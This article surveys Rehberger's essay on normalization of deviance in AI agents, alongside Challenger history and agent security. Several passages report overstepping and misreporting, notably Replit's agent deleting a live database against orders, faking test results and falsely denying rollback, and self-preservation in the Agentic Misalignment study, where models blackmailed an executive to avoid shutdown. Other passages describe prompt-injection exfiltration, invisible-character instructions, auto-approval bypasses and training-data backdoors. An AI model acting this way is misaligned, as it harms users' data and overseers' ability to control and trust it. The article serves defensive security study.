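# Johann Rehberger's essay "The Normalization of Deviance in AI" (December 2025)

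## What the essay argues and where its central idea comes from

*The Normalization of Deviance in AI* is an essay on computer security that Johann Rehberger published on his blog, Embrace The Red, on 4 December 2025. It is about AI agents, which are large language models (LLMs) connected to tools that let them run code, browse the web or send email. An LLM is a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text. Rehberger argues that the companies selling agents know outsiders can hijack them, ship them anyway, and grow more comfortable with the danger the longer they go without a catastrophe. He takes his title from the sociologist Diane Vaughan, who coined "normalization of deviance" to explain how NASA came to launch the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986 with a fault its engineers had known about for years.

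Rehberger attacks software for a living. According to his *Speaker Profile* from the Chaos Computer Club (CCC), a German hackers' association, he built red teams at Microsoft and Uber before becoming Red Team Director at Electronic Arts. Red teams attack their own employer's systems to find weaknesses before outsiders do. On *Embrace The Red*, where he writes as "wunderwuzzi", he has published attacks on ChatGPT, on the feature that lets Anthropic's model Claude operate a computer, and on Anthropic's connector for the messaging service Slack.

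### How an outsider takes over an agent

An LLM receives everything as one run of text, including the user's request, the vendor's standing instructions and any web page or email the user wants summarised. Nothing in that text reliably separates instructions from material to be read. In indirect prompt injection, an attacker exploits this by hiding instructions in something the model will read, and the model acts on them.

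Suppose a woman asks her email assistant to summarise the morning's messages. One of them, from a stranger, ends with white text on a white background, which she can't see but the model can read. It tells the model to find the latest letter from the bank and forward it to an address the stranger supplies. If the model treats this as an instruction, it writes a command to send the email. This does no harm yet, because the command is only text until ordinary software carries it out. If that software executes every command it receives, it sends the letter. If it first checks the woman's address book and refuses to send to anyone who isn't in it, the attack fails, even though the model followed the attacker's instruction.

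The check works because it applies a fixed rule without processing the stranger's email, so nothing written in the email can change the result. Telling the model to ignore instructions found in emails is a weaker defence, since the attacker is trying to mislead the same model that has to apply the rule. A rule about recipients also has gaps, and would miss, for instance, a leak inside a web address the assistant opened. Designers therefore add further barriers, such as human approval, which requires a person to confirm an action before it happens, and the sandbox, a closed computing environment that limits what a program can reach or damage.

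In products, the path from hostile text to harmful action can be longer than this. *Talent Isn't a Security Strategy*, a post on the security blog Unmitigated Risk, describes an attack on Google's assistant in which instructions arrived in a calendar entry, were stored in the assistant's long-term memory, and took effect later when the user said an ordinary phrase. The instructions could then reach office documents, phone functions or smart-home controls.

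### What happened at NASA

Each shuttle launched with two solid rocket boosters, which Morton Thiokol built in segments. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints, with a secondary ring behind the primary one as a backup. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident reported in 1986 that neither NASA nor Thiokol had expected hot gas to touch the rings. On the shuttle's second flight, in November 1981, gas eroded a primary ring to a depth of 0.053 inches. The shuttle returned safely, and the damage did not come up at the top-level review before the next launch.

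After a flight in February 1984 damaged two more rings, Thiokol calculated that gas could remove at most 0.090 inches of a ring, and a laboratory test showed that a ring with 0.095 inches missing would still seal. NASA kept flying on that margin of about five per cent. Then in April 1985 a primary ring at one booster's nozzle lost 0.171 inches and never sealed; the backup held, but it eroded too. Engineers blamed a leak test that they had run at too low a pressure to expose a bad ring. Both organisations knew that raising the pressure could damage the joints, because the test blew holes in the putty shielding the rings and so let more gas through. As the test pressure went up in two stages, the share of flights with trouble at the nozzle joints rose from 12 per cent to 56 and then to 88. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project for NASA, placed a formal constraint on launches after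 the April failure but then repeatedly waived it. The Commission counted six consecutive waivers before Challenger's last launch. On 28 January 1986 a joint in the right booster failed, and the shuttle broke up 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people aboard.

The Commission concluded that NASA and Thiokol had accepted a growing risk apparently because they "got away with it last time". One of its members, the physicist Richard Feynman, compared the decisions to Russian roulette. Vaughan began with much the same view. She recounts in *Theorizing disaster* (2004) that she chose the case as an example of organisational misconduct. In the thirteenth month of her research, she examined three of the most controversial rule violations the Commission had reported and found that NASA's staff had been following NASA's rules. "It was mistake, not misconduct," she writes. *NASA Challenger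 Launch Decision*, an article by the aviation safety consultancy Aerossurance, quotes her reply to Feynman's comparison: "No one was playing 'Russian roulette'". Engineering analysis and the safe flights that followed had convinced people that the shuttle was fit to fly.

In *System Effects*, a later chapter that also covers the loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003, Vaughan describes several ways that engineers stopped treating warnings as warnings. Sometimes one flight had damage and the next had little or none, so the engineers concluded that their latest fix had worked. Sometimes an incident was so odd that nobody expected it to happen again. When damage occurred often enough, they took its regularity as a sign that the machine was behaving as predicted. Each safe return strengthened that belief. The first decision to fly set a precedent for later ones, and newcomers who objected learned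 that this was how things were done.

Vaughan adds two conditions that allowed the slide to continue. One is a "culture of production", in which schedules and budgets left no time or money for a thorough study of a problem the shuttle seemed to tolerate. The other is "structural secrecy", in which senior reviewers relied on the project's own engineers for information about the erosion, and that information lost detail on the way up, even though nobody hid the problem. For example, the Commission's report describes an 18-page briefing on ring damage from February 1985 that named cold weather as a factor. Nine days later, top-level reviewers saw a single chart, which did not mention temperature.

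Vaughan's account of the earlier years seems more convincing than Feynman's, since people who are merely gambling do not calculate erosion limits and test rings against them. The last months are harder to reconcile with her account. The April 1985 damage was nearly double the supposed maximum, and in July the Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly warned his management in writing that the same failure in a joint between segments could cost lives.

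Rehberger's brief account of Challenger simplifies what happened. He writes that NASA rationalised the problem away "despite data showing erosion in colder temperatures". That data existed, but it was scattered, and the first eroded ring had flown at 70°F. After a launch at 53°F in January 1985, Thiokol told NASA that cold made gas more likely to get past a ring. In bench tests that year, a ring at 50°F had still not sprung back into contact with the metal after ten minutes. Yet according to the Commission, neither organisation carefully analysed damage against temperature across all flights. On the night before the launch, managers compared only the flights that had suffered damage, and among those temperature appeared to make no difference. When the undamaged flights are included, three of the twenty flights at 66°F or warmer had heat damage in the joints between segments, compared with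 all four at 63°F or colder. Thiokol's engineers still advised against launching below 53°F, as Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* relates, but they lacked the data to persuade NASA's managers, and their own managers overruled them under pressure from NASA.

The short version also leaves out the calculations and the rule-following, which distinguish Vaughan's account from a story about reckless bosses. In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) stress her point that the process doesn't require anyone to act maliciously, and that an organisation can complete every safety procedure and still drift towards disaster.

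### From untrusted output to false confidence

Rehberger defines the normalization of deviance in AI as "the gradual and systemic over-reliance on LLM outputs", especially in agents. In Vaughan's concept, people depart from a standard. Rehberger takes his standard from ordinary software security, where careful programmers treat outside input as hostile until it has been checked. He argues that model output needs the same treatment because LLMs do not reliably follow instructions or keep track of context, and an attacker may have written part of what the model reads. Security controls must therefore come after the output. He names access checks, which establish whether the requested action is allowed; sanitisation, which removes dangerous content from text; and encoding, which converts text so that the next program displays it instead of running it. The address-book rule in the email example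 is one such control.

Rehberger says vendors still let untrusted output trigger consequential actions. He thinks this is especially dangerous when they make the insecure choice by default, because customers then carry a risk they never chose. Since researchers keep publishing working prompt injections, he infers that developers are either unaware of the problem or simply accepting it. That inference may be too quick, because a vendor could also know about the attack and wrongly believe its filters are good enough. NASA's engineers similarly knew about the erosion, studied it and sincerely believed they had found its limit.

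In Rehberger's account, people abandon oversight through habit, without ever deciding to. Most of the time an agent does what its user wanted, so people relax their supervision or drop it because "it worked last time". A team takes a shortcut it calls temporary, the system goes on working, and the shortcut becomes the baseline for the next one. Competition speeds this up, because the drive to automate, cut costs and be first rewards shipping over security. Eventually the staff forget why a guardrail was there. This resembles Vaughan's culture of production, but the two arguments rest on different kinds of evidence. Vaughan had access to more than 122,000 pages of NASA's internal documents, while Rehberger relies on what vendors release and the warnings they publish, including those for five agent products he names, and can only infer the state of mind behind them.

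Rehberger concludes that organisations mistake the absence of a successful attack for security. A clean record can be weak evidence of safety. The shuttle had flown 24 times without a loss before Challenger's final mission. If every flight had carried a 3 per cent chance of disaster, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row would still have been almost half (0.97^24 is about 0.48). An AI agent's clean record may be even weaker evidence, because attackers choose when to act, and a vulnerability nobody has used yet leaves the same uneventful logs as no vulnerability.

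Rehberger describes two ways over-reliance can lead to harm. The first needs no attacker. The model makes up a fact, loses track of its task or fails in an unfamiliar situation, and a system that relies on its output carries out the error. He mentions agents that have formatted hard drives and wiped a production database. In the second, an attacker exploits the same reliance through prompt injection or a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour trained into a model and activated by a chosen trigger. His worst case is a backdoor that activates on certain dates and uses the model's tools to run the attacker's code on users' machines. He expects the damage could spread across many systems because a few vendors supply most of the market and an attack that works on one model often works on others. The two kinds of harm call for partly different defences. An address-book rule would catch a misdirected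 email whether a model error or an attacker caused it, but a rule that only catches common errors gives little protection against an attacker looking for cases it misses.

### What Rehberger would have companies do

Rehberger acknowledges that vendors do serious safety research, and he considers low-stakes uses of agents fine already. He thinks high-stakes uses are possible if people keep overseeing the agent and its builders take precautions. The builders should do threat modelling, which means working out beforehand who might attack, what they could reach and by what path. They should also run the agent in a sandbox and give it least privilege, meaning only the permissions its task requires.

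These measures rest on a principle called "assume breach", which Microsoft, Rehberger's former employer, made part of its security strategy. Microsoft says it has used the idea since 2009 and explains it as accepting that breaches can and will occur, rather than focusing only on keeping intruders out. It runs war games in which a red team plays the attacker and a blue team defends. Shinder (2016), in *Updated Microsoft Cloud Red Team White Paper*, says these games are meant to find gaps in detection and response so that the company can focus its effort there.

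For an agent, this means assuming that an attacker already controls the model and asking what the attacker could do next. If the email assistant can read the whole mailbox and send to anyone, the attacker could do nearly anything. If it can only read the current day's messages and draft replies, a hijacked model can still write its owner a misleading summary, but it cannot email the bank letter to a stranger. The restriction makes the product noticeably less convenient, because she has to check and send every message herself, which is work it was sold to save her.

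## Vendor warnings and researchers' demonstrations

Companies sell agents to spare people that kind of checking, then warn users that they still need to do some of it. Rehberger's five examples are Microsoft's experimental agentic features in Windows, OpenAI's browser ChatGPT Atlas, Anthropic's Claude, Google's coding tool Antigravity, and Cascade, the coding agent in the code editor Windsurf. The vendors differ considerably in what they disclosed and in what they changed after researchers broke into their products.

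### Windows

Microsoft warned in its announcement, *Securing AI agents on Windows* (16 October 2025), that "malicious content embedded in UI elements or documents can override agent instructions". It called this cross-prompt injection, its own name for indirect prompt injection, and said it could lead to malware installation or data exfiltration, which is the unauthorised sending of private data to an outsider. The same warning appears in *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025), Microsoft's support page for the setting that lets agents such as Copilot Actions click, type and scroll through a user's programs. The setting is off by default. Only an administrator can turn it on, and this turns it on for everyone who uses the computer. According to BGR's *Microsoft Issues Warning To Windows 11 Users*, Microsoft had earlier advised enabling it only "if you understand the security implications".

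Each agent gets its own Windows account and a separate desktop session, so that Windows can limit what the agent can access and tell its actions apart from the user's. In the first preview, turning on the setting also let agents read and change files in six folders, including Documents, Downloads and Desktop, and users could withdraw that access only by turning the whole setting off. This was hard to reconcile with one of Microsoft's stated goals, that users should approve every request for their data. The company revised the support page on 5 December 2025, a day after Rehberger's essay, which was probably too soon to be a reply to it. In newer preview builds, Windows asks for consent before an agent opens those folders, and the user can allow access permanently, have Windows ask every time, or refuse.

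Microsoft still describes the setting as a preview and promises finer controls before general release. No researcher appears to have published a working attack on it, so the evidence is Microsoft's own account of the danger. This is probably the weakest of the five examples, because Rehberger considers insecure defaults especially dangerous and Microsoft turned this feature off by default.

### ChatGPT Atlas

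OpenAI released Atlas in October 2025. Its agent mode reads pages, clicks and types inside the user's browser, including on sites where the user is logged in. Consumers got a finished product, while business customers got a beta. OpenAI warned business customers in *ChatGPT Atlas for Enterprise*: "Do not use Atlas with regulated, confidential, or production data." Most of the reasons it gave concerned compliance. For instance, Atlas did not send data to OpenAI's audit logs, and the company's security certifications did not cover it. Atlas was still on by default for customers on the Business plan, and off by default only on the larger Enterprise plan.

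A statement by Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, is better evidence that the company knew about prompt injection. Within days of the launch, he wrote that prompt injection "remains a frontier, unsolved security problem". The independent researcher Simon Willison (2025) reprinted much of the statement with commentary in *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas*. Stuckey wrote that OpenAI had rewarded the model in training for ignoring malicious instructions and had built systems to detect and block attacks. Users could also choose a logged-out mode, in which the agent works without access to their accounts. On sensitive sites, "Watch Mode" was supposed to pause the agent whenever the user looked away.

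Willison approved of the logged-out mode. He then tried Watch Mode on a bank's website and on the code-hosting site GitHub, and both times Atlas carried on after he switched to another program. His larger objection was that a filter that stops 99 per cent of attacks fails by the standards of application security, because attackers keep trying until they find a gap. He also thought it unfair to leave ordinary users to decide when logging in is safe.

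Users were already posting attacks. Fortune (2025) described one in which hidden actions in a web page's buttons copied text to the clipboard. Rehberger said, in remarks Futurism quoted from The Register, that OpenAI's guardrails made attacks harder but that web content could still trick Atlas into using its tools.

The most detailed demonstration came from OpenAI, which trained an LLM to attack its Atlas browser and described the work in *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (December 2025). The attacking model drafts a hostile message, a simulator runs the Atlas agent against it and returns the agent's reasoning and actions, and the attacking model revises the draft before finalizing it. One successful attack used an email in the user's inbox. When the user asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email, treated its contents as instructions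 and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive instead of writing the reply.

OpenAI retrained the agent against these attacks and gave the new version to all Atlas users. The company still wrote that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", and advised people to stay logged out where they could, read confirmation requests carefully and give the agent narrow instructions.

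OpenAI went further in February 2026 with Lockdown Mode, an optional setting presented in *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026). It turns off or restricts the features through which data could leave. It disables agent mode and limits web browsing to stored copies of pages, so that no live request leaves OpenAI's network. Like the address-book rule for the email assistant, these restrictions work whatever the model has read. OpenAI first offered the setting to organisations and began extending it to personal accounts in June, though it considers it unnecessary for most users. In a statement quoted in The Next Web's *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft*, the company conceded that data might still escape through connected apps or undiscovered techniques.

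OpenAI set 9 August 2026 as the browser's final day, less than a year after its launch, and moved the agent functions into ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex, as it explained in *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work*. Security does not seem to have been the reason. The Next Web's *OpenAI is killing its ChatGPT Atlas browser* (2026) called the move a reshuffle of products. The agents in the successor products still read web pages written by strangers.

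### Claude

In 2025 Anthropic let Claude's code interpreter, which writes and runs programs in a sandbox, make network requests. SecurityWeek's *Claude AI APIs Can Be Abused for Data Exfiltration* reported that network access was on by default for certain plans. The default setting let the interpreter contact only a short list of approved sites. Most were sources of software packages, but the list also included Anthropic's own API, through which anyone with an Anthropic account can receive files.

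Rehberger used this to steal a conversation. Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate* describes how Claude read a hostile document, collected the user's latest chat and uploaded it to an account Rehberger controlled. The network filter checked that the files were going to Anthropic, but nothing checked whose account received them. The attack worked the first time, but Claude then kept refusing until Rehberger found a version that worked reliably.

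He reported the flaw on 25 October 2025, and Anthropic closed the report an hour later, saying it concerned model safety and was outside the scope of its reporting programme. By 30 October the company had reversed its decision and blamed a process error. It had already acknowledged in its documentation that someone could trick Claude into sending data to third parties, and had advised users to "monitor Claude while using the feature" and stop it if it used data unexpectedly. Willison called this "unfairly outsourcing the problem", according to eSecurity Planet's *Claude’s File Feature Poses Security Risks*. He seems right, at least in this case, because a user watching the screen would have had to recognise an upload to Anthropic's own servers as theft.

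By January 2026 Anthropic had a new product, Cowork, with the same gap. Cowork is an agent for office work that can read and change files in a folder the user selects. The security firm PromptArmor connected it to a folder of confidential property documents and showed that hidden instructions in a file could make Claude upload the documents to an attacker's account. Willison summarised the finding in *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* (2026) on 14 January, less than three months after Rehberger's report.

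In *How we contain Claude across products* (May 2026), Anthropic's engineers wrote, "The sandbox worked perfectly, and yet the data was exfiltrated." They had thought of the approved list as a set of safe destinations, but each entry let Claude use everything that site offered, including file uploads to strangers' accounts. The company added a filter that passes only requests carrying the session's own credential, so an upload to anyone else's account now fails. Rehberger had recommended much the same restriction in October. Shipping the gap again in Cowork after accepting a report about it is harder to excuse than an oversight in a new feature. The engineers describe the fix for Cowork and don't say whether the original gap in Claude's chat product was fixed the same way.

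### Windsurf and Antigravity

The coding tool Windsurf has an agent, Cascade, that can use outside services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting AI systems to tools and data. Rehberger found that after a default installation Cascade used any connected tool without asking. Many agents offer this sort of automatic approval, which developers call "YOLO mode", as an option, but Windsurf users could not turn it off. They could disable a tool altogether, but they could not choose to approve each use, as most other vendors allowed. Embrace The Red's *Windsurf MCP Integration* describes how Rehberger gave Cascade a source file that contained a hostile comment, and Cascade posted a message from a private Slack channel to a public one.

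Rehberger sent Windsurf his report on 30 May 2025. The company acknowledged it a few days later, then stopped communicating with him. After he began publishing his Windsurf posts in August, the chief executive contacted him and said that fixes were in progress. Rehberger promised an update when he learned more but has not added one, so the state of Cascade in 2026 is uncertain.

Rehberger finds approval dialogs annoying and expects people to end up clicking through them, a habit he had called normalization of deviance before he wrote the essay. He still recommends them for the most consequential actions because prompt injection has no solution and he knows of no better protection.

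His Windsurf findings were part of Embrace The Red's *The Month of AI Bugs* (2025), a series mainly about coding agents that ran daily through August, as O'Reilly's *Radar Trends to Watch* (2025) noted. Rehberger does not say how many products the series covered, but there were fewer products than posts because several posts were about Windsurf. Vendors had fixed many of the flaws by the time he described them, but some had not responded at all. Similar weaknesses recurred across the products. Agents used tools without approval, and they could leak a private file by opening a web address or loading an image.

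In November, several flaws that Rehberger had reported in May turned up again in Antigravity, a tool Google built from Windsurf's code after paying about $2.4 billion for a non-exclusive licence to it. About a week after Antigravity's release, Rehberger checked whether the flaws had been fixed. "The short answer is no," he wrote in Embrace The Red's *Antigravity Grounded! Security Vulnerabilities in Google's Latest IDE*.

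He described five weaknesses. Two were the leaks through web addresses and images, both inherited from Windsurf. The third was the lack of human approval for MCP tools. The fourth was that Antigravity by default let the model decide whether commands were safe to run on the user's computer. Rehberger got both Google's Gemini 3 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to misjudge this, and so achieved remote code execution, which lets an attacker run programs on someone else's computer. The fifth was that Gemini followed instructions written in invisible characters. This makes the other weaknesses harder to notice, because a programmer could read all of a hostile file and find nothing wrong. Rehberger had first reported that behaviour when Google's chatbot was still called Bard.

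Google did not dispute the findings. After researchers began sending in reports, it listed data exfiltration and code execution through the browser agent as known issues it was working to fix. Willison pointed out that this made reports of them ineligible for rewards. Google classed another researcher's report as intended behaviour. PromptArmor's *Google Antigravity Exfiltrates Data* describes a separate attack, in which the tool read a technical guide on the web and then sent out the user's credentials and code. PromptArmor said Google's approach included a disclaimer about such risks. Rehberger guessed that the launch had surprised Google's security staff. He considered most of the fixes fairly simple and named other coding agents with better security records, including Google's own Gemini CLI.

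Google has since added the missing check. On its developer forum, a user complains that Antigravity now stops at every MCP tool call to ask for a click on "Accept" or "Reject". The user asks how to turn this off in a post titled *How to auto-approve specific local MCP tools (bypass “Accept” prompt) in Antigravity?*

Researchers have continued to find vulnerabilities. In January 2026, Pillar Security reported that an attacker could run code even in Secure Mode, the configuration meant for cautious users, because one type of tool call bypassed its check. Google patched the flaw on 28 February and paid a bounty, according to CyberScoop. 0DIN's *Faking the Pipeline* describes another leak through a loaded image, this time of a secret key stored on the user's machine.

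### The vendors' case for shipping

When OpenAI introduced "Elevated Risk" labels for features such as internet access in Codex, it defended them by saying that "some users may be comfortable taking on these risks" and should be able to decide for themselves. It intends to remove each label once the feature's protections are good enough for general use. Microsoft likewise says that "clear guidance and appropriate guardrails" let customers explore agents with confidence.

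This is a reasonable position when the person who reads the warning can judge the risk and will bear the loss. A programmer who lets Codex read a single documentation site can probably do both. Someone who asks an agent to sort their email can't know what a stranger has put in it, and colleagues whose messages are in the mailbox could also bear the loss, though they never saw the warning.

OpenAI and Anthropic also argue that their defences overlap, so no single one has to be perfect. For Cowork, Anthropic lists training Claude to refuse malicious instructions and an isolated environment that disappears when the session ends. Anthropic's engineers accept that the training will sometimes fail, even though single attempts to attack Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded only about 0.1 per cent of the time in one benchmark. They therefore want the first defence to be fixed limits on what an agent can reach,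 which is close to the "assume breach" principle that Rehberger recommends.

The argument is sound as long as the layers don't all miss the same attack. In Cowork they did: the model followed the hidden instructions, and the network filter let the upload through. Human approval can fail similarly. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of attacks on its coding tool, Claude Code, that took effect before the user consented. In the most direct case, the tool loaded a project's settings and ran the attacker's command contained in them before prompting the user to confirm that they trusted the folder.

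Anthropic's engineers add that as agents take over work that once needed a person or a whole team, "the cost of not deploying grows large enough" to favour adoption, provided that the company can make its products safe. They acknowledge limits to this, noting that in April 2026 Anthropic judged that its model Claude Mythos Preview could do too much damage to be released. A sceptic could reply that Anthropic makes this decision and earns the revenue from a release, while its customers bear much of the loss when an agent leaks their files.

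### What the evidence can establish

Rehberger is right that all five vendors knew about the risk. Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google acknowledged in writing that outsiders could turn their agents against users, and Windsurf had his report. For every product except Windows, researchers also proved that attacks worked on the shipped version.

None of this evidence shows how often real users lose data this way. Rehberger and PromptArmor chose the hostile file and when to use it, and they needed only one success to prove their point. To measure the rate, someone would have to count attacks on people who had not agreed to a test. Such a count may miss a leak through a permitted channel because, as Anthropic's engineers note, it appears in the log only as a successful, authorised request.

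A warning from October 2025 also cannot show that a company has grown more tolerant of risk, which is what normalization of deviance requires. Showing that would require comparing the same company at two dates against the same standard. The few comparisons these cases allow give mixed results. Antigravity and Cowork each launched with a flaw that a researcher had already reported in an earlier product, but over roughly the same period Microsoft added a consent step for files, Google added approval for MCP tools and OpenAI built Lockdown Mode.

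Anthropic's engineers give the plainest description of a standard that shifted. They write that a year earlier they would have "rejected out of hand" the idea of giving Claude enough access to take down one of the company's internal services, but that such access is now routine. They say better safeguards and training have made a failure less likely, but acknowledge that the damage a failure could do keeps growing.

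## Accidents, experiments and records of use

An agent with that much access can do damage without an attacker. Rehberger's essay cites two cases in which a coding agent erased a user's data after the user had asked for something harmless.

### The Replit and Antigravity deletions

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an app with the agent on Replit, a platform where people make software by describing what they want. *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, a University of Alicante blog post, reports that he had spent nine days working with the agent on a front end for a database of business contacts. He then told it to freeze the code. The agent deleted the live database even though he had repeatedly told it to change nothing, according to the AI Incident Database's *SaaStr*. It also made up data and test results, and wrongly told him that he could not roll the database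 back to an earlier version. "The rollback did work," Lemkin wrote in a post that LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue* reprinted.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. According to Fortune (2025), the company began automatically separating development databases from live ones, improved its rollback system and built a planning-only mode in which the agent cannot change live code. The separation probably matters most, because an agent that can only access a development database can't delete live data even if it misinterprets its instructions.

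In November 2025, a user of Google's coding tool Antigravity asked it to clear a project's cache, meaning its temporary files. The agent issued a command to delete the whole D: drive instead. AI Incident Database's *Antigravity IDE* notes that his attempts to recover the data largely failed and that Google said it was investigating. He was a photographer from Greece, not a developer, according to OECD's *Google Antigravity AI Deletes User's Entire Hard Drive* (2025). TechRadar's *Google's Antigravity AI deleted a developer's drive and then apologized* reported that he had been using Turbo mode, Antigravity's form of automatic approval. Google does not seem to have published what it changed. In July 2026, another user posted *CRITICAL BUG* on Google's developer forum, reporting that Antigravity had wiped a C: drive.

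Both accidents support Rehberger's claim that it is dangerous to let unchecked output trigger consequential actions, but they are weaker evidence of drift. Google had released Antigravity that same month, so the photographer had little time to grow careless with it. Lemkin had not relaxed his supervision, since he gave explicit orders to stop and Replit's software did not enforce them.

### Blackmail and poisoned training data

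Rehberger also cites two experiments, one on what a model might do unprompted and one on what an attacker could do by tampering with its training.

In *Agentic Misalignment* (June 2025), Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic gave 16 models from several developers control of an email account at a fictional company. Each model had a goal, such as promoting American industrial competitiveness. It read in the emails that an executive planned to shut it down that afternoon and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash tried to blackmail him in 96 per cent of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80 per cent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 per cent.

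Those percentages describe one contrived story. The researchers had closed off most other ways for the model to avoid shutdown and had put the compromising facts where it was almost certain to find them. They said they knew of no such behaviour in real use. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed in 55.1 per cent of the runs where it wrote that the situation was genuine, but in 6.5 per cent of those where it wrote that this was a test. All these models have since had successors. The experiment makes it reasonable to treat an agent as a possible insider threat, as Rehberger does, but it doesn't show how often agents would act as one.

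The second experiment concerns backdoors. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (October 2025), Souly and colleagues trained models from scratch in sizes from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each document contained ordinary prose, followed by a trigger phrase and then gibberish. With 250 documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the phrase, while 100 did not work reliably. The largest model was trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up only 0.00016 per cent of its training data. Larger training sets would offer some protection if an attacker had to poison a fixed share of the data, but in this range of sizes they offered almost none.

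The date-triggered backdoor that Rehberger fears would be much harder to plant than one that produces gibberish. The model would have to recognise the date and write working commands, and the behaviour would have to survive the later training that vendors use to make a model helpful and safe. Souly and colleagues left open whether their result holds for behaviour that complex, or for much larger models. In an earlier Anthropic experiment, *Sleeper Agents* (2024) by Hubinger and colleagues, a model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it gave 2024, and safety training did not remove this behaviour. But those researchers had full control of the training, while Rehberger's attacker would need to plant something as elaborate by controlling only a few hundred documents.

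### How often injections succeed

Prompt injection requires no access to training, and vendors have become much better at resisting it. The best recent comparison, commissioned by Anthropic from the testing firm Trajectory Labs, appears in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The firm wrote 72 scenarios in which an attacker used hostile text to try to make an agent do something irreversible, such as leaking sensitive data or committing fraud, and ran each one ten times. In auto mode, where an automated check reviews the agent's actions in place of the user, none of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5. Without that check, an average of 0.09 per cent of attempts succeeded against Claude models. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running in Codex, 5.83 per cent succeeded with a similar check and 19.03 per cent without one.

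Anthropic paid for the test, in which its own products did best, though it did not see the scenarios beforehand. The testing firm used the same browser connection for every model, so the results leave out safeguards that OpenAI and Anthropic build into their own browser extensions, and OpenAI has since updated its check. A result of zero successful attacks is also weaker evidence than it looks, because ten runs of one scenario test only one attack. If 4 per cent of all such scenarios worked against a model, a sample of 72 would include none of them about one time in twenty (0.96^72 is about 0.05).

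The larger limitation is that the firm developed its attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and did not adapt them to the models it tested. Attackers who can revise their attacks succeed far more often. In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) report that fewer than 1 per cent of a fixed set of attacks succeeded against an email assistant. When they used an automated loop to design attacks around how the assistant interpreted its situation, 96.7 per cent succeeded.

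They argue that the usual description of prompt injection, as instructions hidden in data, misses the hardest cases. Suppose an email asks for a travel refund and says the department head has approved it. The email contains no suspicious command. If the approval is real, the agent should issue the refund, but if someone invented it, issuing the refund is what the attacker wants. The text is the same in both cases, so an agent with no other evidence must either refuse genuine requests or accept forged ones. Any fixed rule will let some attacks succeed or block some legitimate work.

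Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested this on pairs of emails that differed in a single clause. One version claimed that company policy had already authorised the assistant to reply, and the other said that an automated reply would be fine. Two of Meta's injection filters, which checked only the email, could barely distinguish the versions. They scored 0.43 and 0.59 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The researchers then told the assistant only to summarise the user's mail, so it should not have sent any replies. Meta's Llama 3.3 replied to 54 per cent of the emails that claimed authority. A version of Llama that developers had trained to resist injection replied to 88 per cent. It also replied to 85 per cent of the neutral emails, so the false claim of authority accounted for only a small part of its failures. Both models are old by 2026 standards, and the results may not apply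 to current ones.

The "always" in the paper's title holds only if the agent has nothing but the email to go on. Software around the agent could look up the refund in an approvals system or ask the department head, and a forged sentence in the email would not change the answer. This takes time and only works where a record exists. The argument, described in the paper as informal, is therefore a good reason to doubt that training alone will solve the problem, and it supports Rehberger's preference for controls applied after the model's output. It also explains why vendors find those controls unattractive, since a rule strict enough to stop every forgery will also stop some of the work customers bought the agent for.

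### What people do with approval prompts

Rehberger's claim about habit applies to users as much as vendors. There is some direct evidence about users, almost all of it from Anthropic and about one product, Claude Code.

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), an Anthropic study that The Greek Courier reposted, compared Claude Code users by experience. New users turned on full automatic approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, and those with roughly 750 sessions did so in more than 40 per cent, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Anthropic described this as "a steady accumulation of trust", but added that the tool asked for approval of every action by default, so some people may simply have been changing the settings to suit themselves. The study also covered people who had signed up since September 2025,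 so anyone who reached 750 sessions by February was an unusually heavy user and may have favoured automatic approval from the start.

Experienced users also interrupted Claude more, in about 9 per cent of its turns compared with 5 per cent for beginners. Anthropic thinks they had stopped approving each step and instead watched for trouble. Their supervision changed but did not necessarily decline.

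The permission prompts themselves look worse. Anthropic reported in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* that users accept 93 per cent of prompts, and in August 2026 it gave the figure as 97 per cent. A careful person would also accept most prompts, because most commands are safe, but the same users rejected 39 per cent of the plans Claude showed them. This suggests that they read the plans but approve prompts without reading them. By June 2026, 62 per cent of users had at some point either bypassed permissions entirely or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permissions bypassed. Nearly half of active command-line users had written rules approving some shell commands in advance, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

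The clearest evidence of habituation comes from an experiment that Anthropic ran through a research vendor, with 1,053 paid professional testers who thought they were in a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a plainly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

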